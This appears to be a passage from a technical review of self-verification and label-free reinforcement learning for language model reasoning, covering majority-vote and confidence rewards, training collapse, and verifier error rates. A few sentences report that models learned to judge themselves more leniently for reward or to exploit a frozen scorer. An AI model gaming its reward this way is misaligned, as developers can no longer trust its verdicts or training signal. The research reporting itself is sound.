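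The good fit is weak evidence that the gap causes the improvement, because many processes that level off look exponential and training directly lowers the uncertainty of the selected answers. Lower uncertainty can also accompany lower accuracy. On MATH, with true-or-false verdicts, two of the Phi models became more certain but less accurate after several epochs. Sun and colleagues suggest that training had reinforced wrong answers to which the model gave high probability.

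If the verifier limits how much a model can improve, adding answers from a stronger model should raise that limit. To test this, some of the selected answers were replaced with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH, this raised final accuracy from 45.1% to 46.2% for Phi-4-mini and from 49.2% to 52.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, where the small models were nearly as accurate as DeepSeek-V3, it barely changed one model's accuracy and lowered the other's by 0.8 points. Whether the outside answers came early or late in training made little difference.

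### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it trains on its own verdicts instead of an answer key. The study used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If A says "B and I are both knaves", A can't be a knight, because a knight wouldn't lie about being a knave. A is therefore a knave and the statement is false, so B must be a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder. With eight people, there are 256 possible combinations of knights and knaves.

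In the basic method, one model plays both roles under different prompts. As generator, it writes eight solutions to each puzzle. As verifier, it judges each solution 16 times. If at least 60% of these votes call a solution correct, it counts as positive, and if at least 60% call it incorrect, it counts as negative. The method discards anything in between. It then pairs a positive solution *y_w* with a negative solution *y_l* to the same puzzle *x* and trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes the average of

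$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference copy. Minimizing this loss makes the preferred solution more probable relative to the other, and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. For oracle supervision, which trains on ground-truth verdicts, the researchers used the answer key to label the solutions and kept everything else the same.

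The main model was Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, it solved 31.0% of test puzzles with two to eight people. One round of training on puzzles with two or three people raised this to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% when training used the answer key. The best result without a key, 44.8%, came from a curriculum of puzzles with two or three people followed by puzzles with four or five.

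Qi and colleagues summarize the shortfall as 8 to 13 points, but they compare every method with the 53.3% reached after two rounds of training with the answer key. The gap for a single round is smaller when the amount of training is equal.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Own verdicts (%) | Answer key (%) | Share of the key's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, 2–3 people | 40.7 | 46.6 | 62% |
| One round, 2–5 people mixed | 41.1 | 48.8 | 57% |
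| Two rounds, 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 62% |

With more training, the gap between using the answer key and using the model's own verdicts widens from 5.9 to 8.5 points, though the verdicts consistently produce about 60% of the improvement that the key does. These figures slightly overstate how well the verdicts work, because the table uses the best of several voting thresholds for them. In the second stage of the curriculum, other thresholds gave results as low as 40.1%, and a developer without an answer key would not know which to choose.

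The answer key helped most at the end of training. Training on the model's own verdicts in the first stage of the curriculum and on the key in the second also reached 53.3%, so replacing the key in the first stage did not lower accuracy. Reversing the order gave at most 48.0%. On puzzles with two or three people, three rounds of self-judgment brought the model to 44.1%, while two such rounds followed by one with the key brought it to 52.6%.

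Training carried over to harder puzzles of the same kind. After one round on puzzles with two or three people, accuracy on those with six to eight rose from 10.3% to 17.5%, compared with 21.4% when the labels came from the key. The curriculum raised it to 20.6%, compared with 28.2% when the key was used to label both stages.

Few of these gains came from puzzles the model could not solve before. Over three rounds, the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues read this as sharpening, in which training moves probability towards answers the model already favours, though researchers dispute what pass@k can show about new abilities.

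### How poor verdicts can still teach

The 4B model was a surprisingly bad judge. Given 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it classified only 55% correctly and rejected 24 of the right ones. Preference training can still work because the errors partly cancel. If a random accepted solution from that set is paired with a random rejected one, the pair favours a right solution over a wrong one about 30% of the time and a wrong one over a right one about 20% of the time. In the other half of pairs, both solutions are right or both are wrong. Useful pairs therefore outnumber harmful ones by about three to two, which gives a weak push in the right direction that accumulates over thousands of pairs.

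After one round, accuracy on the same test was 72%, and the number of wrong solutions accepted fell from 21 to 9. A second round of self-training added only 2.6 points, while a second round with the answer key added 12.5. The remaining mistakes are more likely to be systematic, since random noise in the verdicts would not easily explain these figures. A generator and judge that share weights tend to make the same errors, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also notes, and voting 16 times does not remove an error that the model makes every time.

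Training on more varied problems helped less. Qi and colleagues used 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions without checkable answers. Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on 500 MATH problems and 2.9 on word problems with tables, but lost 0.2 on GSM8K. Its score on the knights-and-knaves puzzles rose by only 2.2 points. Doubling the data to 40,000 samples lowered accuracy on the puzzles and the table problems.

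They suggest that the model can't reliably tell sound open-ended arguments from plausible but flawed ones. That may be right, but they had no answer key for OpenThoughts3 and so could not test it. On ordinary MATH problems, the 4B model's verdicts were right at least 80% of the time, far more often than on the puzzles. The model also had less room for sharpening in mathematics, where it scored 75.8% on one attempt and 93.8% within 32 attempts.

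### Model size and the remaining gap

Adding revision gave the most favourable result. The verifier explains what is wrong with a solution and the generator rewrites it, for up to four rounds. When the verifier rejects one draft and accepts the next, the two drafts become a training pair. The table gives the best result for each method after training on puzzles with two or three people.

| Accuracy on all puzzles (%) | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Answer key, no revision |
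|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

With revision, the 12B model came within 0.8 points of its score with the answer key, a difference no larger than the variation between test runs. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-judgment becomes much more effective as models get larger, but they leave open whether the trend continues beyond 12B.

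The comparison is uneven because training on the model's own verdicts included revision, while training with the answer key was a single round without it. A 12B model could probably score higher than 53.6% with a key, since the 4B model reached 53.3% after two rounds. The key also helped the larger model less, adding 6.1 points at 12B and 15.6 at 4B, probably because the 12B model already solved 78% of the easy puzzles used for training.

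Without revision, training on the model's own verdicts produced 62% of the gain from training with the answer key at 4B and 59% at 12B, so there is no sign that the gap closes with scale. Revision seems to help the larger model more, raising its share to 87%, compared with 72% for the 4B model. But Qwen2.5-7B, which is between them in size, reached only 16% with or without revision, so the model family may matter more than the number of parameters.

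Larger models are more accurate judges. On 60 knights-and-knaves solutions, Gemma 3 27B gave correct verdicts 68% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt's wording, while the 4B model did so 53% to 60% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are also harder to detect. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that stronger models became less useful as judges of their own answers and more useful as judges of answers from other model families. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and training for reasoning could strengthen this bias.

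The 12B result shows that self-judgment can do well on puzzles with definite rules when the model is already fairly good at them. Showing that the gap closes with scale would require training larger models on puzzles hard enough to leave room for improvement, and giving the models trained with the answer key the same revisions and number of rounds as those trained on their own verdicts.

### Training the verifier

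The methods above use the model's judgment largely as it is, but a developer can also train that judgment. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge its own solutions, with correctness labels from an answer key, also made it better at solving problems.

The judge needs to be updated as the generator improves. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more errors as the generator improved, while updating both reduced them. In a programming experiment, *$V_1$* (2026) likewise found that training the judge on the model's current solutions worked better than using solutions collected beforehand. But when one model both generates and judges, updating it can teach it to get more reward by judging more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) counters this with labelled examples and a penalty for accepting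 too much.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, went further and trained the verifier to explain mistakes, since a label of right or wrong doesn't show where an argument fails. A model that can't find the flaw unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. They therefore ran the same model under two prompts, as a teacher and as a student. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, the attempt and a reference solution, while the student's leaves out the solution. The student writes its own feedback and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A second reward, based on the answer key, trains the student to give the right verdict. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

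The experiments used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier on difficult mathematics problems. The "Hard" set contained problems the model solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts, and the "Hardest" set contained those it never solved. At test time, the generator could revise its solution up to 20 times in response to feedback. On the Hard set, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the Hardest set, accuracy with the trained verifier reached 5.5%, up to twice the figure with the untrained one. Training on verdicts alone helped only marginally, and fine-tuning on the teacher's written feedback did not help.

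The improvement came partly from better explanations. When the researchers supplied true verdicts throughout, the untrained model's feedback raised accuracy on the Hard set by 5.2 points over simply stating that the solution seemed wrong. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

The same recipe did much better on difficult science questions. Accuracy on the Hardest set was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% after training. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 8.0% on the same set, though without the repeated revisions.

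Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained verifier to improve the generator. They took a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under RLVR and continued its training with feedback from the verifier between attempts. The reward still depended on whether the final answer matched the answer key. Accuracy on first attempts, without the verifier, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard set and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest set. The same amount of extra RLVR without feedback brought no gain.

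Most of that improvement did not require reference solutions. In a further comparison, first-attempt accuracy was 23.7% after RLVR alone, 29.8% when the generator trained with its own untrained feedback, and 31.2% with the trained verifier. The last two methods differed more after 20 rounds of revision, reaching 39.4% and 43.3%. Wu and Raghunathan accurately describe the version with untrained feedback as not using oracle solutions, but an answer key still determined its reward.

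This is the best reply to the pessimistic reading of the knights-and-knaves results, because it shows that a model's ability to judge can improve beyond its initial level. It doesn't show that a model can do without outside information, since the verifier learned to explain mistakes from reference solutions and an answer key determined every reward. Self-trained verification would weaken the case for external verifiers much more if a verifier trained on problems with known answers could then supply the rewards for problems without them. Wu and Raghunathan did not try this. During training, their verifier advised the generator but did not set its rewards.

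## Rewarding agreement and confidence

Developers can also train a model without verdicts on whether its answers are correct. They can reward the answers the model gives most often or most confidently, assuming that a consistent or confident model is usually right.

### Majority votes and self-certainty

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, rewards agreement among a model's answers. The model answers a problem several times, and the most frequent answer becomes a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct without outside confirmation. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The problems can be the test questions themselves, without their answers.

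In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in training rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 12.9% to 40.2%. Random rewards have also raised this model's scores on MATH, so its gains should be interpreted cautiously. At the start of training, 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because when the vote picks a wrong answer, most of the other wrong answers differ from it and correctly earn no reward.

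The 92% figure overstates the quality of the rewards. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong and only two of them give the same answer. Scoring against an answer key would give all eight a reward of zero, and GRPO would learn nothing from the group. Majority voting rewards the two matching responses, so six of the eight rewards are still correct, but those two responses get an advantage of +1.73, which trains the model towards their mistake.

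INTUITOR, which Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards confidence. Its reward, called self-certainty, is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *U* gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The self-certainty reward measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from *U*, averaged over the response. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61, whichever token is correct. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) point out in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* that majority voting needs a single standard answer to each problem. Self-certainty does not need one, so it can score any text.

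### How the majority answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where majority-vote training leads. For a given problem, let π_k be the current model. An update looks for a new model π that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π_k:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

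Define a reweighted version of the current model,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible update.

Under majority voting, *r* is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for the rest. A full update therefore multiplies the probability of each majority response by e^(1/β) before rescaling. If *p* is the total probability of the majority answer and *p′* its probability after the update, then

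$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, and β = 1. One full update raises the odds of the wrong answer from 1.5 to 4.08, a probability of about 80%, and a second raises them to 11.1, or about 92%. Accuracy falls from 40% to about 20% and then 8%. If the right answer had started at 60%, the same two updates, with identical rewards, would have raised accuracy to about 92%.

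He and colleagues extend this to many updates. Their theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. Under these assumptions, *p* approaches 1, so the model ends up always giving its initial majority answer. The remaining probability, 1 − *p*, shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) at each step.

These assumptions do not quite yield that result. Gains of 1 point, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on would satisfy the second assumption, but they would take *p* from 60% to only 62%. The proof relies on a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed share η of the distance to the full update. Near the end, the remaining probability then shrinks at each step by a factor of about

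$$1-\eta\,\big(1-e^{-1/\beta}\big)$$

This equals e^(−1/β) only if η = 1, as He and colleagues note in the proof. Actual training takes partial steps. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the remaining probability falls by about 6% per step, compared with 63% at the stated rate.

The derivation also measures the penalty from the current model, which changes at every step. Developers often measure it from the fixed starting model instead, in which case *p* would settle at 80% in the example. This difference may matter little in practice. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs, and they also tried β = 0.005, for which e^(1/β) is e^200. The theorem is useful for predicting the direction of training, but not its speed.

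To check that the majority answer stays the same during training, the researchers trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Ordinary runs use eight responses, which makes the vote much noisier. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the less likely one wins an eight-response vote about 17% of the time and ties about 23% of the time.

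The mathematics is less rigorous for confidence rewards. He et al. sketch a similar argument for rewards that always increase with the probability of a response. Self-certainty does not meet that condition, and they argue only informally that rewarding it has the same effect.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, another competition. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with true labels. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more often, but its accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, or roughly one pass through the problems.

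Changing the settings affected when the model collapsed but rarely prevented it. With 32 responses per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. Runs with eight or fewer completed the whole pass without collapsing. Sampling more responses makes the vote more reliable, but it also pushes the model more consistently towards the majority answer. The penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When the researchers combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes.

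Larger models did not hold out longer. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.

The five rewards in the comparison failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. At 99% per token, a 100-token response has a probability of 37%, and a 200-token response has 13%. The two rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a model can easily predict a repeat of text it has just written.

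He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable for all such rewards. Their own evidence is weaker for self-certainty, which neither collapsed nor improved accuracy much in several one-pass runs. Gupta and Joshi cite longer runs by other researchers in which it did collapse. They also describe an experiment in which a frozen copy of the model did the scoring, and the model in training learned to exploit it after about 100 steps. A scorer that changed along with the model held up for 150 steps.

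Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to what they call a self-confirming reward bias in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. The model rewards its own confident mistakes, and training then makes it more confident in them. When the majority answer is wrong, responses that give it are wrongly rewarded and correct responses are wrongly denied a reward. The share of wrong rewards is the sum of these two groups' shares, so rewards get worse as agreement on a mistake grows. In the 60–40 example, the two groups include every response, so every reward is the opposite of what an answer key would give.

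Tan and colleagues measured the size of the reward errors, how closely the rewards followed the model's own answer frequencies, and whether the errors favoured wrong answers or penalised right ones. To separate these effects, they trained a small model on arithmetic with true rewards that they had corrupted. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding rewards from right ones, because a false reward pushes the model towards a wrong answer as well as weakening the push towards the right one. In ordinary self-rewarding runs, the errors grew over time and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

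Their remedy pools the votes of several models so that no single model's confidence determines the reward. It performed 6.2% better than the best single-model method and 3.6% worse than training with true labels. Pooling cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the cause more directly by using true labels only to mask the wrong pseudo-labels. Accuracy then stayed stable, which suggests that the wrong labels were the cause.

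### Learning from wrong answers

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH problems, for 100 passes, rewarding each response according to its average log-probability. They tracked the model's default answer, which is the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In 22 of the 25 runs, the default answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two runs went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually right from early on, even though the default answer was wrong.

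Surprisingly, training a model on a problem it gets wrong can help it with others. In one experiment, He and colleagues picked six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained the model on each alone. Each time, its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding confidence on one makes it more decisive on the rest, where its most confident response may be correct. However, the two test problems had already improved in the earlier runs, so the researchers had picked cases in which greater confidence was known to help. The experiment therefore can't show how often greater confidence does harm.

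A broader test used 32 problems, and the majority answer was wrong for almost all of them. After 100 steps none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. This may be partly because the model learned the expected output format, which it can do even from wrong answers. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues attributes the first gains from such training to learning this format.

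Small training sets were also more stable. The researchers trained for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, and the model collapsed on sets of 512 or more but not on sets of up to 128. They suggest that with a small set, the model overfits to the few problems without changing its general behaviour. This is supported by their finding that its output probabilities moved about twice as far from the original with 512 problems as with 32. GRPO probably contributes too, because all eight responses to each problem in a small set soon agree, and training then stops changing the model.

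This makes test-time training a relatively safe use of majority voting. Training on the 40 AMC 2023 problems improved accuracy on them and on AIME 2024 without collapse. But training can reinforce mistakes even when it stays stable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of 500 MATH problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. In another study, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, even though their average accuracy held steady or rose.

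Sharpening alone does not explain one result. He et al. applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The trained model's single attempts reached 68.1% accuracy, while a majority vote among 1,024 responses from the original model reached only 50.8%. Training that only locked in the original majority answers could not have beaten that vote, so some majorities must have changed, perhaps because learning on one problem carried over to another. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Gupta and Joshi report only 40.2% for the same method, model and test.

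### Adding a few outside checks

Checking can work better than counting votes even when the model does the checking. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model judged its own solutions, and accuracy rose well above the level reached with a confidence reward. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The untuned version succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. He and colleagues class this as an external reward because arithmetic is easy to check, but the model being trained still judges the solutions.

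*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added an external check to majority voting. For each problem, the model writes eight responses and votes. A separate system translates the problem and the majority answer into Lean and tries to prove that the answer is correct. If it succeeds, the responses with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. Each time a problem comes up, the system makes one proof attempt instead of one for every different answer.

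A proof can fail because the answer is wrong or because the translation or proof search went wrong. In either case, JURY-RL uses a fallback reward called ResZero, which slightly penalises the majority answer and compares the remaining answers with one another. If five responses give answer A, two give B and one gives C, the rewards are about −0.002 for each A, +0.108 for each B and −0.204 for C. These rewards average zero and mainly push the model from C towards B.

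The table compares ways of handling a failed proof, after training on 7,500 MATH problems. Scores are averages over nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Average score (%) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote, no proof | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof, or else reward the majority | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
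| Proof, or else no reward | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, or else ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

With ResZero, average scores are almost the same as with an answer key, but scores on some benchmarks differ more. On Qwen2.5-7B, using the key gave a score 4.6 points higher on AIME 2024, while JURY-RL scored 4.9 points higher on the broader MMLU-Pro.

If the majority answer in the third row earns the reward whether or not the proof succeeds, the rewards should be the same as in plain majority voting, yet the two Qwen models scored 4.4 and 7.3 points lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the reinforcement of unverified answers, but plain voting reinforces them too. Unless the two versions differed in some other way, results must vary widely between runs. In that case, ResZero's advantage of at most 1.9 points over giving no reward may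 not be reliable.

The proof system also made errors. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. It accepted 88.0% of right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute its errors to steps such as the translation into Lean, not to Lean itself.

Another option is to obtain true labels for some of the problems. Wang and colleagues limited these labels to 20% of the problems and developed a method called CARE to choose which ones to label. One small classifier predicts whether each pseudo-label is right. For the doubtful ones, a second classifier predicts how much the true label would change the GRPO advantages. That change is largest when every response gives either the right answer or the same wrong answer and the wrong answer is in the majority, because the true label then reverses the whole update. CARE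 keeps the pseudo-labels that look reliable, obtains true labels where the predicted change is largest and discards the remaining problems.

| Average on six mathematics benchmarks (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.89 | 14.72 | 25.39 |
| Majority labels only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| True labels for a random 20% | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| True labels for 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
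| True labels for all | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Majority labels alone produced 58% to 70% of the gain from true labels, close to the roughly 60% that Qi and colleagues found for a model's own verdicts on logic puzzles. CARE produced 85% to 95%. Wang and colleagues aim for the highest accuracy at any point in a run, so these scores may understate the damage from collapse. In their training curves, runs with randomly chosen labels still collapsed.

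Both obtaining true labels and discarding doubtful pseudo-labels seem to matter. A version that chose labels using the exact change in advantages, but kept all the other pseudo-labels, scored 34.95% on the 4B model, below CARE. Training only on a random 20% of the examples, with true labels, worked better than also training on the other 80% with majority labels.

An outside check can help even when it is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 experiment by Liao and colleagues in which answers accepted by a tool-based verifier got more weight in a majority vote. Only 25% to 39% of the accepted answers were correct, yet training on the weighted votes beat training on plain majority votes in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers that the verifier rejected made results worse. On hard problems, perhaps 15% of responses are right, so a verifier whose accepted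 answers are right 30% of the time is still informative. Weighting uses that information without removing correct answers that the verifier rejected.

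## External verifiers and the errors they make

An external verifier's errors do not come from the model, unlike those in any verdict the model produces alone. Majority votes and confidence rewards reinforce a mistake the model makes often, but a correct answer key rejects it every time. Answer keys also contain errors, such as misprints, but these have no particular tendency to match the model's mistakes.

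An outside source does not guarantee this independence, because a judge model from another company may have been trained on much the same text as the model it judges. In their survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi cite one in which the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Measuring a verifier's errors

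A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Let r\* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the reward the verifier gives. The two error rates are

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate answers and 100 of them are correct. A lenient check with 10% false positives and no false negatives accepts all 100 correct answers and 90 of the 900 incorrect ones, so 53% of its 190 accepted answers are correct. A strict check with 1% false positives and 30% false negatives accepts 70 correct answers and 9 incorrect ones, so 89% of its 79 accepted answers are correct. The strict check gives much cleaner data for fine-tuning, although it rejects 30 correct answers.

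Reinforcement learning compares answers with each other, so what matters there is how differently the verifier treats right and wrong ones. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference, which statisticians call Youden's index, is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J. The expected reward is ρ⁺ + J r\*. If a share *a* of the answers is right, the group average is ρ⁺ + J a. GRPO subtracts this average, which removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves J(r\* − a), the true signal scaled by J.

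By this measure the lenient check is better, with J = 0.90 compared with 0.69. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ. When 10% of answers are right, this gap is 2.29 for the lenient check and 2.56 for the strict one, compared with 3.33 for a perfect verifier. When half are right, it is 1.81 for the lenient check and 1.44 for the strict one. The strict check therefore gives the stronger signal on hard problems, and the lenient one on easier problems.

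This may explain some conflicting advice that Gupta and Joshi found in the literature. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) recommends prioritizing precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, while *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking at J.

### Error rates of answer matchers and judges

Programs that match final answers to a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common matchers on mathematics, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference after checking them against human ones. Over 99% of the answers each matcher accepted were right, but on average the matchers accepted only 86% of right answers, and only 78% on the hardest dataset. A matcher may not recognise, for instance, that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The matchers rejected right answers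 more often when they came from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, they accepted fewer than 60% of right answers.

How often a matcher accepts correct answers depends heavily on its configuration. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

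Judge models err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones, though there are exceptions. The first three columns of figures in the table give measurements that Gupta and Joshi collected and the values of J those measurements imply. The last column shows what share of accepted answers would be right if 10% of all answers were right.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J | Accepted answers that are right |
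|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher, MATH | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Language model as judge, MATH | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 22% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 77% |

The last row is less comparable because the researchers made its wrong answers by corrupting right ones. Other verifiers have other weaknesses. Unit tests miss bugs, a proof checker accepts a valid proof even if the statement it proves was badly translated, and judges that score writing against a list of criteria also tend to be lenient.

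Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's error rates also change as the answering model improves. Gupta and Joshi tested a judge without an answer key, and the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model got stronger.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues worked out what J implies for training when the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Let *p* be the probability that the model gets a particular problem wrong. In their simplest version, with many answers per problem and small updates,

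$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With a positive J, mistakes become rarer. With J = 0 nothing changes on average, and with a negative J the model learns to be wrong.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the unit test verdicts. The table gives the average over five runs on 594 other problems.

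| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8 |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The direction of change fits the theory well. Rad and colleagues also conclude that a positive J affects only how fast the model learns, not where it ends up, but their runs do not show this. The models with noisy verdicts were still behind after 1,410 steps and were not trained long enough to see whether they would catch up. The conclusion also does not follow from the equations when training penalises drift from the starting model, because accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J and longer training does not close the gap.

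False positives did more damage than false negatives at J = 0.3. The J/σ formula explains this better than the result about late training that Rad and colleagues connect it with. At the start of training, when 12.8% of answers were right, J/σ was 1.56 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. The late-training result favours a verifier with no false negatives, which did worse here.

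Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed every verdict on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH, compared with 75.9% when all verdicts were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the verdicts on 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The pattern of errors matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversing the verdicts for up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. The same paper points out that the errors of judge models are neither uniform nor independent, so we may learn little about them from experiments with random reversals.

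### Errors that follow the model's own mistakes

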